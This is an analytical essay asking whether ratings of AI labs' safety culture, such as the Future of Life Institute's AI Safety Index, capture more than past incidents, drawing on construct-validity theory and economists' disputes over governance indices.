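# Do ratings of AI labs' safety culture measure anything besides past outcomes?

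## What does a rating of an AI lab's safety culture claim to measure?

Safety ratings are grades that outside organisations publish for AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI systems. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, seven reviewers gave nine companies grades ranging from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Raters base their grades on indicators, which are single items of evidence such as a written policy, a test result or a news report of harm. Some indicators concern technical safeguards, while others concern safety culture. Safety culture is the shared values, habits and expectations that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals, such as releasing a product before a rival does.

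Regulators and investors are interested in safety culture because it should carry over from one AI model to the next. A technical test covers a lab's current model, while a habit of stopping when something looks wrong should also help with future models. That makes a culture rating attractive as an early warning, and also as an explanation when something goes wrong.

Suppose a lab has a serious accident, and reviewers conclude that the lab must have been careless and lower its safety culture grade from B to D. A year later, a commentator cites the D to explain the accident. This reasoning is circular, since the reviewers would have left the grade at B without the accident. The same fault arises whenever someone uses a score derived from outcomes to explain or predict outcomes. Development economists found a version of it in indices of national institutions, many of which recorded how well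 a country had done.

### Culture and climate

A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that April's reactor explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. People in the industry began using the term before anyone had settled what it meant. To settle its meaning, the same group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" which ensures that, as an overriding priority, safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve.

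Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so the group proposed to judge culture by its "tangible manifestations", such as whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods are available and whether they stop and think in an unforeseen situation. The group expected every organisation to reply that it did all this already, and it warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. Outcomes were also part of the evidence for culture almost from the beginning. The group told assessors to look at the plant's own record, including unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure and the number and severity of significant events. It held that, in the long term, a plant's safety performance reflects its culture.

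Inferring a safety culture from an accident requires an accurate account of the accident, which can take years to establish. The first report on Chernobyl put most of the blame on the plant's operators. When the same group updated its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), it stood by its general conclusions but gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

Safety climate is a narrower idea than safety culture. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, by Beus, Payne and colleagues, follows the psychologist Dov Zohar in defining climate as employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, so a climate score describes perceptions at the time of the survey. It might show that in March most engineers believed their managers would support them if they held up a launch. Whether the managers would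 actually support them is a question about culture. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, which makes it easy to mistake a survey of employees' perceptions for a measurement of the organisation's habits.

### Outcomes, practices and constraints

Culture has to be inferred from something, and the available evidence is of quite different kinds.

An outcome is something that happened: an accident, a harm, a case of retaliation against an employee, or a period without any of these. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were responding to an outcome when they marked xAI down over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of minors.

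A safety practice is something an organisation does whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI has outside experts test its models before release, and could do so for years without an incident.

A constraint is a durable rule or power that binds leaders even when they would prefer to act otherwise. California's law SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, and it forbids retaliation against employees who report such dangers to the authorities. OpenAI's executives cannot waive these requirements, but they can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group, so that group's reviews count as a practice rather than a constraint.

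The distinction matters for circularity because a rater can record practices and constraints before any accident happens. It also matters for what "culture" means. If a lab's leaders want to suppress an employee's warning and only the law stops them, the lab may be fairly safe and still have a poor culture. Counting the legal rule toward its culture score would credit the leaders with a value they do not hold.

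### What makes a score valid

Psychologists faced this problem before raters of AI labs did, because they also measure qualities that nobody can see. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguished predictive validity from construct validity. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts later outcomes. To study it, an investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome independently, and computes the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities move together. Construct validity is the degree to which the test captures the concept it is named after. It becomes the pressing question whenever no single outcome adequately defines the concept.

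Their example was a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is meant only to predict sweating, the correlation is enough to describe how well it does so. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation is not enough, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. In that case, it should correlate differently with sweating caused by an economic threat. The investigator needs further evidence of this kind to decide between the two interpretations.

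Similarly, if culture ratings correlated with later accidents, the correlation could come from culture or from the labs' size, past record or reputation.

Cronbach and Meehl also pointed out that a test can match the behaviour it is expected to track too closely. Churchgoers ought to score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes towards the church, and a scale that found no difference would be in serious doubt. But a scale that separated the two groups perfectly would also be suspect, because it would seem to measure attendance rather than attitude. By the same reasoning, a culture rating that ranked labs exactly by their number of publicised incidents would seem to be just a count of those incidents.

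A score can go wrong in two general ways, which Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called construct-irrelevant variance (irrelevant content) and construct underrepresentation (missing content). A history exam written in difficult prose partly tests reading, so poor readers get marks that understate their knowledge of history. A history exam that covers only one century leaves out most of the subject. Messick applied these principles to ratings of institutions as well as to tests of people, and he held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself.

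Safety surveys have both faults. Beus and colleagues object, for instance, to safety climate questionnaires that ask how hazardous the job is, because firefighting and offshore drilling are dangerous however well management behaves. Similarly, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more reported harms than one with a few thousand, even if both developers take the same care.

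Whether such content is a defect depends on what the score is for. Messick accepted that reading belongs in the test if the job being predicted requires reading as well as history. Similarly, an insurer who only wants to predict how many claims a lab will generate should include its number of users and its past incidents. Someone arguing that the lab's culture caused the claims should leave both out of the score.

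### How past outcomes get into the score

Past outcomes enter a rating most directly when raters include them as evidence. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has an indicator for "reporting culture", meaning whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear, and its evidence includes documented cases of retaliation. Readers can at least see from the published method that outcomes are part of the evidence, but they cannot remove them and recompute the grade. Each reviewer gives a single grade for a whole group of indicators, weighing them at their own discretion, and the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

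Past outcomes can also affect ratings through what raters already know. A reviewer who is asked only about a lab's procedures may have read about its lawsuits. The likely result is what psychologists call a halo effect, in which an overall impression, good or bad, influences the ratings of particular qualities. Removing the incident indicators would not help, because knowledge of the incidents would still affect the other scores.

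An accident may also change the organisation. Beus and colleagues describe injuries as signals, because employees who see a colleague hurt revise their opinion of how seriously the company takes safety. A survey taken afterwards measures that opinion correctly, but a reader may be mistaken in assuming that the low score describes the workplace before the injury. This is reverse causation, in which the outcome alters the score or the culture instead of the culture altering the outcome. An accident can even raise a lab's score, since frightened executives may respond by hiring a safety team and writing better procedures.

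Raters should still consider accidents, because if weak cultures produce more of them, an accident is evidence of a weak culture. Suppose that in any year a lab with a weak culture has a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident, and a lab with a strong culture has a 10 per cent chance. One accident then doubles the odds that the lab's culture is weak, while a year without one multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which hardly changes them. A short clean record is therefore much weaker evidence about a lab's culture than a bad record is.

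The mistake in the story of the B and the D is using the accident to lower the grade and then using the lower grade to explain the accident. Lowering the grade is reasonable, but the D can't explain the accident because it contains no information about the cause that the accident hadn't already supplied. One can legitimately use the D to forecast the next accident, although one could have made that forecast directly from the first accident without paying for a panel.

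People can come to trust a measure more than the evidence that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometer readings then revealed regularities that touch could not, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. A culture rating that began as a summary of accident records might come to be trusted in the same way, but it would have to provide information that the records do not.

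### A worked example

A score's incremental validity is the predictive power it keeps once past outcomes are taken into account. A small calculation shows how this can fall to zero.

Imagine a large set of labs, each with a culture rating, a count of accidents before the rating and a count of accidents after it. To keep the signs simple, let a higher rating mean a worse culture. The rating correlates 0.3 with later accidents, which a rater might well announce as a success. But past accidents correlate 0.6 with the rating and 0.5 with later accidents. The partial correlation expresses how closely the rating and later accidents move together once past accidents are held fixed:

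(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0 / 0.69 = 0

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the part that the past record accounts for. Here that part is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the observed correlation, so the numerator is zero. A rating made only of the old accident count and random noise, and correlated 0.6 with that count, would also have correlated 0.3 with later accidents. Someone who already has the count learns nothing more about future accidents from the rating, at least in a straight-line forecast.

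If the rating instead correlates 0.45 with later accidents and the other figures stay the same, the numerator becomes 0.15 and the partial correlation about 0.22. Past accidents alone explain 25 per cent of the variation in later ones, and adding the rating raises this to about 29 per cent, so the rating provides a modest amount of information that the accident count does not.

The test is somewhat unfair to a good rating. A lasting culture affects both earlier and later accidents, so holding the earlier ones fixed removes some of the influence of culture itself. It should not remove all of it, because accidents depend partly on luck, which makes a past record an imperfect guide to culture. A rating that measured culture in some other way would normally keep part of its correlation with later accidents. A correlation of exactly zero suggests that the rating reflects culture only through past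 accidents.

The test can also overstate how much a rating measures besides past outcomes. If reviewers have heard of incidents that are missing from the official count, the rating will keep some predictive power after the adjustment, but that power will still come from past outcomes. There are also too few real labs for a precise estimate. With nine companies, an estimated partial correlation of zero has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.7, which excludes very little.

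### Or does it measure publication?

A rating could also measure how much a company publishes, rather than its culture or past outcomes.

A safety rating may reflect how much a lab discloses as well as how it behaves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's Index grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures. The institute added a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. It acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. When it scored the quality of whistleblowing policies, it gave zero points wherever it found no information. Mistral, which says it has a formal whistleblower policy but has not published it, averaged 0.5 out of 10. Without seeing the policy, readers can't tell whether that score is fair.

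In Messick's terms, disclosure affects these ratings as reading ability affects scores on the history exam. It lowers the ratings of careful but secretive labs and raises those of labs that write well about safety. Disclosure is still partly relevant, since the IAEA group treated willingness to be open about safety as one sign of real commitment, and a lab that hides its procedures may have bad reasons for doing so. Disclosure, like accidents, is evidence about culture, but either one distorts a rating that gives little weight to anything else.

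Reading more public documents will not separate the two. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information, which rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld unwelcome findings. They propose that independent auditors see governance records and interview staff, and they list safety culture among the slow-changing matters that need periodic in-depth assessment. An auditor with that access could ask Mistral's employees whether they know of the whistleblower policy and whether anyone has dared to use it.

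## What did development economists find wrong with indices of institutional quality?

Development economists used scores of countries' institutions to explain why some countries are rich and others poor. By the early 2000s, most of them agreed that limited government, in which courts, legislatures and elections constrain rulers, causes economic growth. Much of the evidence came from comparisons showing that countries with better institutional scores were richer and had grown faster. Aid also came to depend on such scores. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2005) explain in *Measuring Governance Using Cross-Country Perceptions Data* that the United States' Millennium Challenge Account required a country to score above the median of potentially eligible countries on a World Bank index of corruption control.

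In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues objected to how institutions were being measured, arguing that most of the scores could not show what economists were using them to show. They also said that a good deal of evidence, including their own, contradicts the view that institutions are unimportant.

### Constraints and choices

Glaeser and colleagues followed the economic historian Douglass North in defining institutions as rules, compliance procedures and moral norms that constrain what people do. They added that a constraint has to last, because people can change a temporary one that they dislike. By this definition, a long-standing electoral law is an institution, but a sensible policy that a dictator happens to favour is not, nor is the presidency of Bill Clinton. To show that institutions cause growth, an economist therefore needs a score that measures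 how far leaders are constrained, regardless of how well they are currently behaving.

One popular score, from the International Country Risk Guide for foreign investors, rated the risk that a government would seize property. Scores went up to 10, with higher scores meaning lower risk. In 1984 the ten safest countries by this measure included Singapore and the Soviet Union. Between 1982 and 1997 the average for all countries rose from 5 to 9. Iran rose from 1 to 9, and Libya and Syria rose from 1.5 to 9. Glaeser and colleagues knew of no significant new limits on these three countries' leaders, who had merely refrained from seizing property for a few years.

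Such a score might help an investor decide where to build a factory next year, but a dictator who chooses to respect property gets the same score as a government that has no choice. If countries with high scores grow faster, that may be because respecting property is good for growth, no matter who does it or why. In that case, the correlation is not evidence that limits on government matter.

Glaeser and colleagues argue that the World Bank's index of government effectiveness has the same weakness. The index combines many assessments of public services, the civil service and the credibility of government policy. Singapore had the highest score in the world, and they describe it as a one-party state whose ruling party had chosen to respect private property.

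A third score, constraints on the executive, comes from Polity IV, a data set produced by political scientists. It runs from 1, for a ruler with unlimited authority, to 7, for a ruler whom other bodies can match or overrule. Glaeser and colleagues thought it was probably the best of the common measures, because it was at least meant to measure limits on power. Yet Haiti scored 1 under the dictatorship that lasted until 1989, 6 when Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidency in 1990, and 1 again after a coup. Its score rose to 6 and then 7 once Aristide returned, but had fallen to 3 by 2000.

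Scores that move so far in a decade mostly reflect who won the last election or coup, and they show little about rules that would outlast the winner. Some of that movement was surely accurate, since a junta faces fewer checks than an elected president.

Haiti is an extreme case of a general pattern. Glaeser and colleagues examined four political measures between 1960 and 2000 and found that the average standard deviation within a country was between 17 and 20 per cent of the scale, compared with about 10 per cent for years of schooling. Among 50 countries, schooling in 1960 accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in schooling in 2000. The equivalent figure for executive constraints was only 9 per cent. The comparison favours schooling, because adults keep the education they received as children and so a national average cannot fall quickly. But 9 per cent is still very low for something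 that economists were treating as a deep and lasting feature of a country.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

If the scores reflected durable rules, they should agree fairly well with countries' constitutions. Glaeser and colleagues compared them with four constitutional measures. Two cover whether a country elects its legislators by a winner-take-all rule and whether it uses proportional representation. The other two are judicial independence, which depends mainly on how long senior judges hold office, and constitutional review, which covers the courts' power to review laws and the difficulty of amending the constitution.

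In their introduction they describe the usual scores as uncorrelated with constitutional constraints, but their own figures show weak correlations. Judicial independence correlates 0.35 with executive constraints, 0.30 with government effectiveness and 0.26 with the expropriation score. The correlations with these three scores are between 0.05 and 0.19 for constitutional review, and between 0.19 and 0.36 in absolute value for the two electoral measures. The scores are much more closely related to income per person, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.79. The electoral measures correlate less than 0.3 with income, and the two judicial measures hardly at all.

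That pattern may not be a flaw in the indices, because constitutions are a poor guide to how some countries are run, and a score that follows actual practice should differ from them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this idea with a survey that asked more than 8,000 firms in 104 countries how easy it was to start a business. The number of days that the official procedures required explained 23 per cent of the variation between countries in the firms' answers. Adding an index of corruption raised that share to 44 per cent and halved the estimated effect of the official procedures. They concluded that firms' experience depends on both the rules and the officials who apply them.

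The corruption index was based on perceptions, so firms that were unhappy with their government might have answered every question negatively. Kaufmann and colleagues reasoned that if general discontent were driving the answers, firms in countries with high tax rates should also have reported more trouble starting a business, but those firms did not. Corruption still mattered after the researchers allowed for firms' opinions of regulation in general. They accepted that discontent might explain part of the result but not all of it.

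Anyone rating a company faces the same trade-off. Written rules are easy to check but may have no effect. People who know the company can describe what happens there, but their opinions may also reflect their general impression of it.

### Which came first?

North and South Korea show how an accurate score can mislead about causes. Both countries were exceptionally poor in 1950 and were dictatorships for the next three decades. From 1950 to 1980, executive constraints averaged 1.71 in the North and 2.16 in the South, both near the bottom of the seven-point scale. Yet by 1980 income per person was $768 in the North and $1,589 in the South, where the dictators had chosen capitalism and secure property rights. South Korea then became a democracy, which raised its average score for the whole half-century well above the North's. An economist who compared those averages with growth could easily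 conclude that constraints had made South Korea rich, even though its economy took off under rulers who faced few constraints.

Over ten-year periods, annual growth rates also varied more among dictatorships (a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points) than among stable democracies (1.5). Glaeser and colleagues took this as a sign that growth in poor countries depends a great deal on what rulers choose to do.

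Studies of institutions and growth often used average scores like South Korea's, covering the same years as the growth rate. Glaeser and colleagues ran the calculation with the average score and again with the score at the start of the period, controlling both times for a country's initial income, initial schooling and climate. With the average score for 1960 to 2000, each extra point of executive constraints went with about 0.21 percentage points more growth a year. With the 1960 score alone, the figure was 0.08 and could easily have arisen by chance. When they took each decade separately, the starting score predicted growth only in the 1980s. Averaging the scores over the previous ten years should have smoothed out swings like Haiti's, but it didn't help either.

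These results are weaker evidence against institutions than they may seem. The standard error of the 0.08 estimate is also 0.08, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.24. That range includes both zero and the 0.21 that the average scores produced. With 57 countries, the calculation can't distinguish a useless score from a fairly useful one. It does show that economists should not have treated the success of the averages as a successful forecast, because each average included scores from after the growth it was supposed to explain.

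Glaeser and colleagues also looked at changes over five-year intervals. A country's schooling at the start of an interval predicted improvement in three of four political measures by the end, while none of the political measures predicted gains in schooling. This fits their view that educated populations build better institutions. But income at the start did not predict political improvement, which does not fit well with the simpler explanation that countries' scores improve because they get richer.

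### Can history separate cause from effect?

The economists who argued that institutions cause growth knew that growth might also improve the scores. In the best-known response to this problem, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used an instrument, which is something that influences the suspected cause and can influence the result only through that cause. They chose the death rates of European settlers during colonisation. They argued that Europeans settled where they could survive and set up governments with limits on power there, but set up regimes to extract wealth from the local population where disease made settlement deadly. Neither a country's present income nor a modern analyst's good opinion of it can have affected how many early settlers died.

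Several studies have used historical or statistical methods to isolate the effect of institutions on income. From these, Kaufmann and colleagues estimated that improving governance by one standard deviation, roughly from Laos's level to Lebanon's, would double or triple income per person in the long run.

The method works only if settlers affected today's income through institutions alone. Glaeser and colleagues pointed out that settlers also brought their education. The logarithm of settler mortality correlates −0.73 with years of schooling in 2000, compared with −0.54 for executive constraints and −0.51 for the expropriation score. It also correlates 0.67 with today's malaria risk, which may hold back an economy directly. When Glaeser and colleagues used the historical data to compare the two explanations, schooling predicted income and executive constraints did not.

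They did not press that result, because settlers had brought many other things besides schooling and government. Their own figures give another reason for caution. The levels of schooling and of constraints predicted from the historical data had a correlation of 0.82 across countries, so the calculation had little information to separate the effects of the two.

Using a historical instrument also doesn't make the score it is paired with a better measure of institutions. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the expropriation score on which the Soviet Union had done so well. They also used a score for executive constraints, which suits their theory better because it is meant to describe limits on power rather than good conduct. But if surviving settlers led to schools, schools led to wealth, and wealth led analysts to think well of a country's government, then settler mortality would predict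 both the country's income and its ratings, even if institutions had contributed nothing.

### Does recent growth colour the ratings?

A separate dispute concerned the last step in that chain, from wealth to the analysts' good opinion. It centred on the Worldwide Governance Indicators, in which the World Bank scores more than 200 countries and territories on six measures, including government effectiveness and control of corruption. The scores combine surveys of firms and households with expert assessments, so they consist entirely of perceptions.

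Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in the *Journal of Politics* in 2007 that perceptual biases distort these indices, and that there is far more reason to think growth improves governance than the reverse. In one test, they tried to predict the government effectiveness scores of about 100 countries from income, schooling, population and the previous two years' economic growth. Countries that had grown faster had better scores. A civil service rarely changes much in two years, so the likelier explanation seemed to be a halo effect, in which assessors give governments credit for a good economy.

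The World Bank researchers who had built the indicators responded in *Growth and Governance* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2006). They first confirmed the finding by running the test on all six indicators in each of seven years. Recent growth went with significantly better scores in 32 of the 42 tests. They then entered income as a logarithm, which is standard practice, and replaced the schooling measure with secondary school enrolment, which let them include about 150 countries. With these changes, recent growth went with significantly better scores in only six of the 42 tests and with significantly worse scores in seven.

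This seriously weakens the original result, which should hold with more countries included. But Kaufmann and colleagues changed the income measure, the schooling measure and the set of countries all at once, so a reader can't tell which change made the result disappear.

They also suggested that the original finding may have arisen because effective governments produce growth over decades, and countries that have grown for decades are likely to have grown in the last two years. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the calculation, the 20-year growth predicted government effectiveness, and two-year growth remained significant in only one of the five years they tested.

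Twenty good years of growth might impress assessors even more than two, so Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with a different measure, the professionalism of the civil service, which Kurtz and Schrank had praised as carefully constructed. Long-run growth predicted that measure too, but short-run growth did not. This supports Kaufmann and colleagues' explanation, although this version of the test had only 31 countries.

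Finally, they asked how much a halo would matter if Kurtz and Schrank's estimates were right. Two years of recent growth would then account for only 1.6 to 5.6 per cent of the differences between countries' government effectiveness scores.

Kurtz and Schrank had also tested whether the indicator predicted growth over the following two years and found that it did not. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that growth over two years is mostly noise and that the benefits of good government take much longer to appear. That is reasonable, but longer periods also give growth more time to change the institutions or the ratings.

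### How strong would a halo have to be?

A country's income is a more likely source of bias than its recent growth, because it correlates about 0.8 with the governance scores. In their 2005 paper, Kaufmann and colleagues worked out how strong a halo would have to be to produce much of that correlation. They treated each score as the true quality of governance plus an error, and split the observed correlation into two parts:

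observed correlation = √(1 − s) × true correlation + √s × halo correlation

Here s is the share of the variation in scores that comes from error, the true correlation is between actual governance and income, and the halo correlation is between the error and income. If the true correlation is 0.6 and s is about 0.06, as the published margins of error imply, the halo correlation would have to be about 0.9 to bring the observed correlation up to 0.8. Nearly all the error in the scores would then have to come from assessors favouring rich countries, which Kaufmann and colleagues thought implausible. They added that some assessors do the opposite. One rating firm told them that it marks rich countries down for failing to reduce corruption when they have the money to do so.

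The argument depends heavily on s, which is estimated from how much the sources disagree. If every source overrates rich countries by the same amount, the sources will agree and the error will look small. Kaufmann and colleagues recognised this and repeated the calculation with margins of error twice as large. The halo correlation then needed to be only a little under 0.6, which is still strong but much easier to believe. They also conceded in a footnote that a much weaker halo from recent growth could distort the scores' correlation with growth, because that correlation is modest to begin with.

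They also argued that the indicators were not just the opinions of business people, because a survey of firms correlated 0.70 with a survey of African households and 0.74 with assessments by World Bank staff. This is good evidence that firms do not have peculiar views about government, but much weaker evidence against a halo effect, because households and World Bank staff also know which economies are doing well.

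More recent research suggests that growth does affect how people judge their governments. Besley, Dann and Dray (2026), in *Growth experiences and trust in government*, combined 11 opinion surveys covering 3.3 million respondents in 166 countries since 1990. They compared people born at different times, who have lived through different amounts of growth. Those who had experienced more growth trusted their government more and thought better of its performance. Recent growth mattered most, and growth during people's formative years had no detectable effect. Growth did not make people more trusting of one another, so the finding does not seem to reflect a more positive outlook in general.

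Comparing people of different ages helps to separate a government's quality from the experience of the people rating it. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old in the same country have the same government today, so if their opinions of it differ according to the growth each has lived through, its present quality can't fully explain the difference. Some of the difference may still be reasonable, since people who have seen a government deliver growth have learned something about it.

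The governance indicators have included opinions of this kind. In their exchange with Kurtz and Schrank, Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged that Latinobarómetro, one of the surveys used to score government effectiveness, contributed a vague question about people's overall trust in government. But it was only one of 17 sources for that score, and the Besley study does not show whether professional analysts respond to growth as ordinary citizens do.

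### What the World Bank changed in 2025

The World Bank revised the indicators in December 2025. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old method set the world average to zero every year, so a country's score showed only how it compared with others at the time. The new method lets the world average move and converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100 with fixed end points. Scores can now rise everywhere if governance improves everywhere.

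The team also applied stricter rules to its 35 sources, excluding both compilations of other indicators and expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing data. This should reduce the chance of counting the same opinion twice. But experts who never read each other's work may still read the same economic news, and the formula for the margins of error still treats the sources' errors as independent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that recent events can influence perceptions, and recommend using the scores alongside objective information such as audit findings. The World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) page also cautions that the scores are often too coarse for designing particular reforms.

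One of the changes may let outcomes influence the ratings in a new way. The team reviewed the indicators of political characteristics and kept those that research had linked to economic or development outcomes. It kept media freedom, partly because studies associate it with lower corruption, and dropped indicators of the right to associate and assemble because the evidence of an economic effect was modest and depended on context. In all, the team removed 27 indicators.

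Choosing some indicators because they are known to be associated with development is sensible in an index for people who care about development, but it makes the index a bad test of whether good governance causes development. The practical effect so far is slight, since the two scores concerned correlate 0.99 with versions that include the discarded indicators. A rater of AI labs who kept only the indicators that had distinguished labs with accidents from labs without them would make the same mistake, and the effect could be much larger because there are so few labs.

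### Applying the lessons to companies

The dispute over countries suggests three tests for a rating of a company's safety culture. One is whether the rating reflects constraints on the company's leaders or their choices. For each indicator, a rater can ask whether the leaders could reverse what it measures on their own, as AI labs have done by withdrawing pledges to pause development. Culture is a difficult case because it is neither a law nor a decision by the chief executive. But North's definition of institutions includes moral norms, and a norm can constrain a leader if enough people are prepared to act on it. Suppose a chief executive wants to launch a model and the engineers refuse to sign off until they have finished testing it. If the launch is delayed as a result, the norm of finishing tests constrains the chief executive. If the chief executive launches anyway and nobody objects,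 the lab's earlier careful testing reflected only what its leaders wanted at the time.

How much a rating fluctuates can also help show what it measures. If a lab's grade drops after a scandal and recovers six months later, while its managers, staff and procedures remain the same, the grade probably reflects the news. Stability is less informative, because a lasting reputation can also keep a grade steady. But a real culture can change quickly when a company doubles its workforce in a year, so a rater who sees a sudden change in a grade should look for a cause inside the company before dismissing the change.

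The remaining test is whether adding an earlier rating to the company's past record improves forecasts of later results. Comparing a company's average grade over several years with its accidents in those same years would repeat the mistake made with South Korea.

Companies are harder to test than countries in some respects. Glaeser and colleagues had dozens of countries and forty years of growth, and still could not estimate the effect of executive constraints with any precision. An estimate for AI labs would be even less certain, because there are so few labs and their ratings go back only a few years. Economists also have a growth figure for nearly every country in every year, whereas serious AI accidents are rare and labs may not disclose their near misses.

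The comparison is also weak because the ratings can serve a different purpose. Economists were testing a theory about limits on power, so they objected to scores that rewarded dictators for behaving well. A regulator may only want to know whether a lab is likely to be careful over the next year. The free choices of the lab's leaders matter a great deal to that, as the choices of South Korea's dictators did to its growth. A rating based on those choices could forecast well while the same people remain in charge and want the same things, but it would be much less useful after a change of leadership. Glaeser and colleagues give the example of China, where Mao, in their view one of the worst dictators for growth, was followed by Deng Xiaoping, one of the best, though nothing had made that succession inevitable.

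## How much of the AI lab ratings is built from past incidents?

The evidence raters use determines whether a regulator can learn anything from their rating beyond the accident record. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence for its AI Safety Index in about 85 pages of grading sheets, so outsiders can check how much of it concerns past incidents.

### How reviewers grade the companies

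The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Staff at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute converted their letter grades into numbers. An A counted as 4.0, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as 0, and a plus or minus moved the grade by 0.3. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, although Information Sharing has ten indicators and Governance and Accountability has only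 four.

Reviewers also had a short description of each letter grade. In the Current Harms domain, an F means "widespread failures" and uncontrolled serious harms. In Governance and Accountability, an F means the company has no credible accountability framework, so a company can fail that domain without any known incidents.

### What the 37 indicators consist of

The table below groups the indicators by the main kind of evidence behind each one. The third column shows what each kind's share of the overall score would be if reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally.

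| Main evidence | Indicators | Share of overall score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past harms | 2 | 6% | Major safety incidents, whistleblowing track record |
| Tests of model behaviour | 4 | 7% | Four sets of safety benchmarks |
| Published documents and statements | 17 | 47% | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, signed pledges |
| Reported practices | 13 | 35% | Outside testing, watermarking, safety research |
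| Binding constraints | 1 | 4% | Company structure and mandate |

Some of these placements are debatable. The indicator for reporting serious incidents to governments counts as a document because it mostly covers commitments, but its definition also mentions companies' track records. Military use of AI counts as a practice, but the evidence on Anthropic includes press reports that the US military may have used its model Claude to help target a strike that hit a school in Iran. Moving both indicators to the first row would raise the share of past harms from 6 to about 10 per cent.

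The true share could be larger, because reviewers chose their own weights. One indicator of past harms is in the Current Harms domain, and the other is in Governance and Accountability. If every reviewer had graded both domains on past harms alone, those harms would have determined a third of the overall score, which is the most they could contribute directly. A reviewer who knows which company they are grading may also have its scandals in mind when judging its documents.

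Only one indicator is specifically about binding constraints, and it shows how hard they are to identify. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors. The trust seems to place a real limit on the company's leaders, though large enough majorities of stockholders can change the arrangement. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated purpose of benefiting society and the environment, but dropped that status in May 2024, so the constraint was not much more durable than an ordinary policy.

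Laws also affect the Index indirectly. The institute gave reviewers summaries of relevant laws as background but didn't tell them how to use these in grading. For watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can detect it), the evidence on the three Chinese companies is a national standard that requires them to label such content. The institute notes that these companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than any safety leadership of their own. Such a rating may describe the companies' conduct correctly, but it is weak evidence of what they would do without the regulation.

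### How much incidents count in Current Harms

Major Safety Incidents and Response is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, and is new there in this edition. The others cover four sets of benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, military use, and whether users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The Future of Life Institute describes documented real-world harms as the reviewers' most consequential observations in this domain, and says they lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. Incidents would have made little difference to the grade if reviewers had weighted all nine indicators equally.

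A comparison of xAI with Google DeepMind supports this. Their models had the same average score on three of the four benchmark sets: 0.87 on a test of social bias and resistance to harmful requests, 0.77 on a test based on regulations and company policies, and 0.57 on a test of general trustworthiness. xAI's model did better on the fourth, scoring 47.1 to Google's 57.7, where lower is better. Yet Google DeepMind received a C for the domain and xAI an F. Watermarking can hardly explain a gap of two full grades, though Google watermarks its text and images and the institute found no watermarking at xAI. The reviewers' criticism of xAI was about Grok's sexualised images.

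The institute had no benchmark results for Meta's model, so Meta's D- could not have rested on them. One reviewer cited a jury's finding that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, which led to $375 million in penalties. Before the trial, Meta had tried to keep any mention of AI chatbots out of it. The verdict may well be evidence of how Meta treats risk, but it is weaker evidence about the people who develop its AI models, because they may not have made the decisions at issue.

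The incident record also depends on who looks for incidents. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about thirty targets. It investigated, banned the accounts and published a report. The attack now appears on the company's incident sheet. A company that had never noticed such an attack would have no entry for it. The indicator partly allows for this because it also covers how well a company responded, but a reviewer can credit a good response only when there is an incident to respond to.

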